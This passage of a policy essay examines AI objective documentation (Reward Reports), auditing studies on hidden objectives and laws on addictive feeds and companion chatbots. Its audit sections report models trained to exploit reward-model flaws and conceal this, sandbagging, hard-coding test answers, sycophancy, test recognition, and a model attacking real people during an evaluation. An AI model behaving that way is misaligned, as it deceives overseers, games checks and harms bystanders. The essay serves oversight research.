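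The *evaluation* section covers tests before release, how well they predict real use, and any surprises since release. Under the template, developers should compare alternative designs "if applicable". Its examples are alternative states, observations and actions, but not alternative rewards, which the policy paper had recommended documenting. This is a serious gap, because a company could complete the section without trying a different objective.

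Finally, *system maintenance* contains a schedule for reviewing the report, the events that would trigger an earlier review, and a changelog of what the developer changed and why. The proposal presents the changelog as its key difference from other documentation.

### Model cards, datasheets and impact assessments

Reward Reports are meant to complement model cards and datasheets. A model card describes what a trained model is for and how it performs, often for different groups of people. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. For the two-post feed, a model card would give the accuracy of the predicted likes and comments, and a datasheet would describe the past reactions in the training data. Neither would have to change if the operator raised the comment weight from 1 to 5.

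Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that model cards describe the parts of a system but not the whole. A chatbot may combine several models and filters, and a separate card for each would not explain how they behave together. Algorithmic impact assessments have the opposite fault, because they cover effects but little of the design that causes them. Canada's version includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no room to elaborate. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short written answers, but scholars who read part of a filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, found it so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

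### Completed reports

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Gilbert and colleagues compiled a Reward Report for it from its published history up to March 2015, when it had about 250,000 users. The report gives the ranking formula in full:

score = 0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of popularity

Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. Both ranks run from 0 to 1. Until version 4.0 in November 2014, the site used only the predicted rating.

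Suppose an old film has a rating rank of 0.80 and a popularity rank of 0.10, while a new release has 0.75 and 0.95. The old formula puts the old film first. The new formula gives the old film 0.73 and the new release 0.77. As with the two-post feed, an accuracy test would not detect the difference. A user might notice that a film with a lower predicted rating came first, but would have to guess why.

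The report also helps a reader spot a possible feedback loop. It explains that users rate only films that they have watched and that appear on a page. A film that moves up the list because it is popular is therefore likely to gain ratings and become more popular still. The report does not draw this conclusion, and it states that the site's data are too coarse to detect such effects. The loop may well be weak, since popularity has a weight of only 0.1.

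The report justifies the popularity term by "empirical evidence that it improves user satisfaction" but does not give the evidence. The authors consider the changelog very important, but its entry for version 4.0 omits the change most relevant to what the site optimises, a new ranking formula that the report mentions elsewhere. The entry does list a new interface, a choice of recommendation models and several other changes.

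They had less information about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The chatbot collected users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for later training. Although they worked with its designers, they left the question about measurement blank. They could not say how often Meta would retrain the model, how it would weigh users' ratings against those of paid workers, or what would prompt a review. They recorded that users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4 per cent of the largest model's messages, so the ratings may reflect only exceptional answers. A laboratory could test thousands of the chatbot's answers without learning these details.

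The most detailed changelog is for an invented deployment, in which software advises self-driving cars on how to smooth traffic at a Californian motorway exit. In April officials find that the software is holding up diesel vehicles. They start monitoring diesel traffic but leave the reward unchanged, because drivers have not complained and accidents have not increased. By June residents of a nearby city are complaining about diesel vehicles in their streets, and officials use the changelog to trace the cause. A test of the software at the exit would not have covered those streets.

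### A report for the two-post feed

A short Reward Report for the two-post feed might contain the following entries. All the figures are invented.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The ranking team runs the feed. The present weights took effect on 1 March. |
| Optimisation intent | The company wants people to see posts they will be glad to have seen. It cannot measure this, so it rewards predicted likes and comments. It monitors hostile comments and surveys users on whether their time was well spent, but rewards neither. |
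| Institutional interface | The feed affects readers, authors and the people whom posts attack. Readers can switch to a chronological feed. |
| Implementation | Score = 1 × chance of a like + 5 × chance of a comment. The company chose 5 because comments are rarer than likes and it expects them to show stronger interest. The score ignores anything that happens after a single viewing. The model retrains weekly on reactions to posts that the feed selected. |
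| Evaluation | In a three-month trial, 12 per cent of comments were hostile in regions with a comment weight of 5, and 8 per cent in similar regions with a weight of 1. Survey answers did not differ. |
| System maintenance | The company reviews the report every three months, or immediately if a trigger occurs. |

The trial compares regions instead of individual users so that it can detect changes in how authors write. It would still miss some of this effect, because some authors write for readers in several regions.

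The company should choose its triggers before it sees the results. For example, it could commit to lowering the comment weight if the share of hostile comments is more than 2 percentage points higher than with equal weights, or if fewer users say their time was well spent. The trial's 4-point difference would meet the first condition. If hostility had been the same in both sets of regions and users had been happier with a weight of 5, the company would have good evidence for keeping that weight.

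Even if the company responds by cutting the weight from 5 to 2, the quarrelsome post still outscores the calm one, by 0.14 to 0.12. The changelog therefore needs a new measurement of hostility as well as the new weight.

### What others have done with the idea

Companies and regulators do not seem to have taken up the template. According to the project's website, many questions remain about which systems it suits. The organisers of a Reward Reports workshop at a reinforcement learning conference hoped to produce more examples and a list of improvements. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face teaches the idea in an online course, and volunteers can contribute reports to a public collection.

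Mehta and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the template, think Reward Reports fall short because they do not track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They suggest collecting users' complaints continuously and sorting them with a standard set of measures, such as the seven in HELM, a language model benchmark whose measures include accuracy, bias and toxicity. This would make reports easier to compare. But HELM measures outputs in fixed scenarios, so it would not show whether people were coming to rely on a chatbot more than they wanted to.

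The policy paper suggested that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could refer to Reward Reports in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST is now revising. The framework's *Manage* section already advises organisations to determine whether a system achieves its "intended purpose and stated objectives", but an organisation could easily conclude that it does if the objectives are vague.

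NIST is also preparing a documentation standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a first public draft, which NIST hopes will go to the ISO and IEC committee for AI standards. The draft covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. In the two-post feed, the comment weight is in the formula that combines the model's predictions, so on a literal reading a company could document the model correctly without mentioning the weight. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has asked NIST for more guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

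NIST omitted documentation of whole systems because the practice is less mature and there is little literature for a standard to build on. That is a sensible reason to wait, but companies have little incentive to develop the practice while no standard requires it.

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) addresses the problem of documentation templates going out of date. It describes software that regularly compares a template with good practice in published model cards, and can score a developer's document against the template. This keeps the template's questions current, whereas a Reward Report is meant to be updated as the answers change.

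### How AI companies say their models should behave

The nearest equivalents from large AI companies are documents like OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They explain in prose how the company wants a model to behave, including what it should do when aims such as helpfulness and safety conflict. In a Reward Report, most of this would come under optimisation intent.

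These documents do not list the reward signals or their weights, and the Model Spec's influence on training depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to following it. The omission mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' ratings in an update that made ChatGPT flattering. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy both before and after the update, so someone who read only that document would have had no reason to expect a change. An up-to-date Reward Report would have listed the new signal under implementation.

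For a chatbot, though, a list of reward signals can be less informative than a description of good behaviour. Knowing that human ratings make up 30 per cent of the reward is little help unless the reader also knows what the raters were looking for. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers against a behaviour document. A user who finds that ChatGPT praises a bad essay, for example, can point to the passage on sycophancy. An assessor would need both documents to check whether the company rewards the behaviour it describes as good.

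### Frequent changes

One objection is that companies change their systems' objectives too often to document them. A ranking team that adjusts its weights every week could spend more time explaining the changes than working on the feed. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge a trade-off between keeping documents detailed and keeping them current, and that continuous documentation can become unmanageable. They recommend writing partial records at milestones instead of leaving everything until the end.

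Much of the work could be automatic. The feed's software has to store each new weight anyway, so a program can copy the number and the date into the changelog. Staff would need to write a fuller explanation only at scheduled reviews or after a trigger. The company would have to compare each new weight with the last one it reviewed. Otherwise, it could raise the comment weight from 1 to 5 in forty steps of 0.1 without triggering anything.

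A model's learned parameters may change every day, but the reward that guides the learning usually changes less often, and the developer can document it. Frequent changes to the parameters are therefore a weak argument against keeping a record.

### Trade secrets

Companies may also object that a Reward Report would expose trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz advise leaving proprietary information out of public documents and expect regulators and business customers to get fuller versions. In the feed's public report, the company might disclose that a comment counts for several times as much as a like, while an auditor would see the exact weights.

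Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold weights than to withhold code or training data. A competitor that learned that a weight was 5 would still lack the prediction model and the users. At least one large platform, X, has published its ranking weights. The risk of gaming is a better reason for caution, because authors who know that comments count for more will try harder to provoke them. But authors can learn this by trial and error, and readers would also gain from knowing it.

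A separate public version could become as vague as the Weibo filing. To prevent this, a regulator could require it at least to name each proxy. If a public version for the health-risk algorithm had named cost as the proxy, a hospital would have known what to ask about.

### Reports that nobody checks

The most serious objection is that a company could complete all six sections, admit that its feed promotes quarrels and carry on as before. Mehta and colleagues describe a precedent. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to document the environmental effects of major projects, but their statements have often served to justify the projects. However, the system also required agencies to respond to every public comment, which opened their decisions to outsiders. For one project in 2020, agencies answered about 59,000 comments.

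Outsiders also sometimes cannot write a voluntary report. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* argues that "the burden of documentation falls on the public" because the companies are largely unregulated, but the BlenderBot report shows that the public cannot document choices a company keeps to itself.

The policy paper argues that a report can have legal force even if no regulator reads it in advance. It describes Reward Reports as "design receipts" that connect a harm to a decision. In a negligence case, much depends on whether the designer could have foreseen the harm. A company whose own trial found 12 per cent of comments hostile instead of 8 would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the extra hostility.

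This would give the documents some force, but it would also give companies a reason not to run the trial or write down the result. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be least informative about the objectives that do the most harm. A legal duty to compare objectives and report the results would make it harder for companies to skip the trial or leave out what it found.

EY has already compared YouTube's public description of its recommender systems with the code, so an outside check is practical. A European harmonised standard could use the template's questions about reward and scaling to define an adequate answer to Annex IV's question about what a system is designed to optimise for. An assessor could then confirm that the developer rewarded what it claimed to, though a model can still learn to pursue something else.

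## Experiments in finding out what a model was trained to pursue

An assessor who reads the training code learns what the developer rewarded, but the model may have learned something else that earned the same reward. Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping assistant to add up invoices and gives it a point for each correct total. In the training examples, users ask the assistant to check their own totals, 98 per cent of which are right. The model could earn 98 per cent of the points by repeating the user's figure. The developer could truthfully state that it rewards correct totals, and an assessor could confirm this from the code, but an assistant that had learned to repeat the user's figure would still approve nearly every mistake its customers made.

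A learned objective, in this sense, is the rule that best predicts what a model does in situations its training did not cover. In this case, an examiner could find it in minutes by submitting invoices with wrong totals. The task is much harder if nobody knows which rule to suspect, or if training has taught the model not to reveal it. Since 2025, researchers have planted objectives in models and asked other people or models to find them, to study how much harder the task becomes.

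### The auditing game of 2025

Most later work builds on an experiment that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The experiment concerns reward models, which developers train to predict people's ratings and then use to score another model's answers. Reward models make systematic errors, and a model that learned to exploit those errors would score well at users' expense.

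The researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. This is the best evidence that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models rate highly, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

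Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three teams had the model weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and writing prompts designed to draw out information that the model's usual replies conceal. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often name.

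Access probably decided the result, but only one team worked without it. The training data also contained documents that described the invented flaws in plain words, so a team that searched for odd material could read much of the answer there. A commercial developer's data would rarely contain such an explanation.

The researchers later compared eight techniques, already knowing what the model had been trained to pursue. One technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it has learned to withhold when answering as an assistant. An auditor can do this without the model weights but needs control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

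The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar game with models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. The audit team again could not identify these models from questions and answers alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns against estimating a detection rate from such a game, because this one had only ten models and one audit team, and a team cannot play again once it knows which models were trained to underperform.

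### Success rates on planted behaviours

Researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like when the investigator is an AI. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. Combining these options gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

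| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
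| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the investigation because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. The three best tools all work by questioning the model and don't need access to its internal activity.

Ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours that show up in most answers, such as flattery or trying to make users emotionally attached. ChatGPT's flattery after its April 2025 update was this kind of behaviour. Chat rarely revealed that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When a helper got that model to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version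 of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the more effective training against confession. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor would not know which group a commercial model resembled.

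A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator then fails to use. One model wrote programs that hard-coded the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Real audits might succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a better one might not have missed that hint. Some planted behaviours may also be too faint to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept only those that showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Seven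 qualified, and a new method that retrains a limited number of parameters worked on all seven. But narrow training like AuditBench's tends to leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find. Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on, and a habit may be easier to spot than an aim that produces different behaviour in different situations.

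Other experiments have had mixed results with tools that examine a model's internals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models. All three internal tools it tested helped an AI auditor recover a bias about race, but one, which alters the model's internal activity, made the auditor worse at recovering a bias about age. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to follow known decision rules with up to four steps. Some were trained with false explanations of their own decisions. It found that auditing could remain difficult even in this favourable setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, current tools do not clearly help AI investigators. These include activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity in plain language.

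For planted behaviours, better questioning has so far helped more than examining the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether such results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally in training.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access an auditor might have. The last column applies them to the bookkeeping assistant.

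| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | That the assistant repeats wrong totals, if the auditor submits any |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different answers | How strongly the user's figure sways the answer |
| White-box | The model weights and all internal activity, with the ability to train the model further | Whether the answer depends on the invoices or on the user's figure |
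| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, records and the developer's own test results | That 98 per cent of users' totals in training were right, so repeating them paid |

Their main argument against relying on black-box access is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. A finite set of questions can prove that a fault exists without ruling out others, so auditors have to guess which questions matter. If a developer knows the questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the fault. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer. An auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one whose outputs are well filtered.

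With white-box access, an auditor could sometimes get evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have good reason to think the model wasn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Such clear evidence will be rare, because a capable model's internal activity will usually reflect what the user has just said.

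*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can use this access with any kind of model, and they test the actual system, so the results should match how it behaves in practice. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google made the much stronger claim that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

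AuditBench gives some support to those who defend questioning, at least against the view that access to model weights matters most. Its investigator never had access to training records, so it provides no evidence against their value. In the 2025 game the successful teams had the training data, and the bookkeeping example suggests why this helps. An auditor can see from the data which rules would have earned the reward, and so knows what to test for. If a certifier could have only one kind of access beyond questions and answers, the code, data and training records look like a better choice than the weights.

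### The access assessors have now

Assessors in existing schemes often have a right to see records but do little to test what a model has learned. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do not have to test a product, and EY compared YouTube's public description with its code but gave no opinion on the design of the algorithms. Notified bodies under the AI Act will be able to examine a trained model, but only as a last resort and for few systems.

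Evaluators of the most advanced models started with limited access. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of voluntary outside audits that involved black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Some companies have since given evaluators much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models but does not certify them.

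Two of METR's recent publications show how much the terms of access and publication can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The evaluators had a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI is speeding up the company's research. They published their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

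Readers of the second assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as they would have to trust a certifier's. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A certifier could insist on the same right.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could give auditors access while keeping their models secret. Auditors could run tests on a developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

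### Models that recognise a test

A bookkeeping assistant might add figures carefully whenever a request looked like an exam and repeat the user's figure the rest of the time. It would pass an audit that consisted only of questions, however many the auditor asked. The argument that a model behaves the same way in black-box tests as in practice depends on the model treating the auditor like any other user.

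UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports on pre-release tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show whether this affected the model's behaviour.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. During automated audits, an AI investigator read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a real choice. It had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a certifier needs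 to know whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test, and the share of transcripts affected does not show this.

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A certifier should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

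Auditors can look for unspoken suspicion in a model's internal activity. One method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models. The first describes the activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors commonly use the method before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. These cases make the 2025 experiment, which planted an interest in graders, seem less far-fetched, but they do not establish that Opus 4.8 had a similar objective.

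Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Yet the need for them is growing. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

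### What a certifier could responsibly attest

No certifier could responsibly attest today that a large language model pursues only its stated objective. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds it 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false alarms. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit finds 58 of them. The other 42 are among the 942 that pass, so the risk that a model has a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent before the audit to about 4.5 per cent for those that pass. If the audit finds only 22 per cent, the average on AuditBench's hardest models, 78 of the 978 that pass have a hidden objective, and the risk falls only to about 8 per cent.

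More narrowly, a certifier with access to the code and training records could responsibly attest to which reward signals the developer used, how the developer weighted them, and whether this matched the developer's written statement. It could then report who searched for other objectives, with what access and for how long, and how often the same procedure finds planted objectives in blind trials. It should also state how often the model's output raised the possibility of a test. Readers could then judge how much weight to give a finding of no other objectives.

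Accreditation could also include blind trials to check that assessors are competent. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows how to set one up. GPT-6 Astra audited medical models, some with planted flaws, through queries alone. The researchers made sure that flawed and sound models responded to every query in the same form, and they checked whether the auditor had tried to inspect the testing tool instead of the model. An accreditation body could give a human audit team a similar mixture of models and publish how many flaws the team found and how many sound models it wrongly flagged as flawed.

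Much of this difficulty applies only to systems whose behaviour comes mainly from training. For the two-post feed, an assessor can read the comment weight and compare the predicted likes and comments with what users did.

Any such attestation would apply to one version of the model. If the developer trains it further, the assessor would have to repeat the search even if the reward signals and their weights stayed the same, because new training examples can teach a different rule. A new set of invoices with more mistakes in the users' totals, for example, might lead the bookkeeping assistant to start adding up the figures itself.

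## Laws that regulate the objective itself

Certification largely lets companies choose the objective, but some laws restrict that choice directly. Since 2022, China has banned recommendation models that induce addiction, and in 2026 it extended the idea to companion chatbots. New York and California restrict "addictive feeds" for children, and the European Commission has proposed rules on addictive design. These measures differ considerably in how directly they regulate the quantity a system is built to increase.

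### China's ban on addictive recommendation models

Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithm Recommendations for Internet Information Services* (2022) forbids companies from setting up "algorithm models that induce user addiction" or excessive consumption. It also requires them to review their models, data and results regularly. Documentation should be no defence under Article 8 if a model induces addiction, whereas the EU's AI Act usually lets a provider keep a questionable objective if it documents the objective and manages the risks.

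However, the article bans models by their effect and gives no measure of addiction. A video app that ranks by viewing time is lawful until an official decides that its users are addicted, and the company can answer that they simply enjoy the videos. If an official set the limit at three hours a day, that number would not come from the rule.

Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the authorities, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners explains. Article 24 requires them to submit information including the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. They have ten working days after launching the service to file, so filing is not advance approval.

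The published text has a heading for the algorithm's purpose, but a company can describe that purpose as generally as Weibo did in its filing. Self-assessment reports stay private, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies state their objectives more exactly in them.

The rules also give users the right to turn recommendations off. A Chinese commentary translated in CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* calls this a global precedent but also discusses likely practical difficulties. The option helps people who use it, but the system's objective stays the same for everyone else.

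### Companion chatbots

China's newer rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. The authorities invited comments on a draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Five government bodies published the final text on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

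According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must not design these services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A separate article of the rules prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships.

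The two provisions work well together. A company that rewarded its chatbot for minutes of conversation would struggle to deny that it had designed for prolonged use. If a company rewarded only thumbs-up ratings and ended up with a flattering chatbot that users depended on, it could say it never intended that result, but the second provision would still apply because it concerns the service's effects on people.

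Before launch, providers must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do so again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when new technology significantly changes the service. The report covers training data, emergency procedures, users' ages and how long they use the service, among other things. Figures on time spent could alert an official to a problem, but the reward signal is not among the listed contents. A company that changed its reward signal from user ratings to minutes of use, while keeping the same technology, might not have to file a new report.

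Fines are low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a more serious threat. App stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment before they list the app.

The rules exclude work assistants, question-and-answer services and educational tools that do not offer continuing emotional interaction. The chatbot for practising Spanish would probably be excluded, unless its gossip became a kind of companionship.

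### Addictive feeds in New York and California

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) restrict the feeds that platforms can show children without a parent's consent. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that both laws limit the personal data that platforms can use for recommendations. A platform can still show children posts from accounts they follow. Neither law defines an addictive feed by what the feed maximises.

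The operator of the two-post feed could stop predicting how each child will react and use the average reactions of all readers instead. If those averages match the chances in the original example, a comment weight of 5 still puts the quarrelsome post first. This feed would use no data about the child, so it appears to fall outside both definitions. But a platform that used a child's viewing history to show fewer dieting videos would probably be operating an addictive feed.

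Legislators had some reason to write the laws this way. An inspector can check which data a ranking system receives, whereas a company can rename its objective, for instance by calling minutes of use "satisfaction". Personalisation probably also helps make feeds hard to leave. But Moehring and colleagues argue that personalisation is the wrong thing to ban, because it also helps people find good content and many alternatives to ranking by engagement depend on it. They add that chronological feeds, the usual fallback, reward accounts that post constantly.

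The trade association NetChoice challenged California's law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In late 2024 a federal judge let the restrictions on feeds go ahead but blocked some other parts. The judge distinguished between algorithms that convey a point of view, as content moderation can, and functional ones, such as those that optimise for time spent. The objective therefore mattered to the ruling, although the law's definition does not mention it.

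In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld most of that decision. It held that whether a feed's algorithm counts as expression depends on the facts about each platform, so individual companies can still bring their own challenges. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general proposed rules in September 2025.

A lesser-known Minnesota law, passed in 2024, comes closer to regulating the objective. According to Moehring and colleagues, it requires platforms to disclose whether and how they assess quality and users' stated preferences, and how they weigh these against engagement. Platforms must also disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. An operator that tried a comment weight of 5 on a large group and found more hostility would have to report both the experiment and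 the increase.

Such disclosure duties may also be open to constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech. A company could argue that requiring it to disclose how it judges quality is similar. A duty to report how much weight it gives viewing time looks easier to defend, since the report would not reveal which opinions the company favours.

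### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the largest infringements.

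Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, a child-safety proposal from September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, it mainly requires companies to provide a way to turn these features off.

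Turning off autoplay does not change how a feed ranks videos. After a teenager turns it off, the first video in her feed may still be the one the model predicts will hold her attention longest.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, finds this hard to accept and expects off switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what most users want.

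A less prominent clause could matter more for objectives. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like a purchase. Consumer law already forbids practices that unfairly distort such decisions. An authority could argue that a ranking system designed to keep people watching after they meant to stop unfairly distorts their decision to continue, even if the app has an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify whether an off switch would be a defence.

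In November 2025, the European Parliament's demands included a ban on "engagement-based recommendation systems for minors" (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Such a ban would regulate the objective itself, but legislators would have to define engagement. Moehring and colleagues warn against treating all forms of engagement alike. Completing a survey in the feed counts as engagement, but it reveals much more about what a person wants than lingering on a video does.

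### The Better Feeds proposal

An expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, wrote *Better Feeds*. The group would let platforms choose their objective but require them to disclose it and test its effects. The institute has since published a toolkit for lawmakers, *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First*.

Under the proposal, a platform would publish the data its ranking uses and every term in its formula. It would also disclose how it measures long-term value to users, meaning what they want on reflection and not just in the moment, and which metrics it uses to judge the teams that design its feed. Those teams' pay can depend on the metrics, so they may reveal more about what a company pursues than any statement of purpose. The group recommends audits because a company could show the public one set of metrics and its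 staff another.

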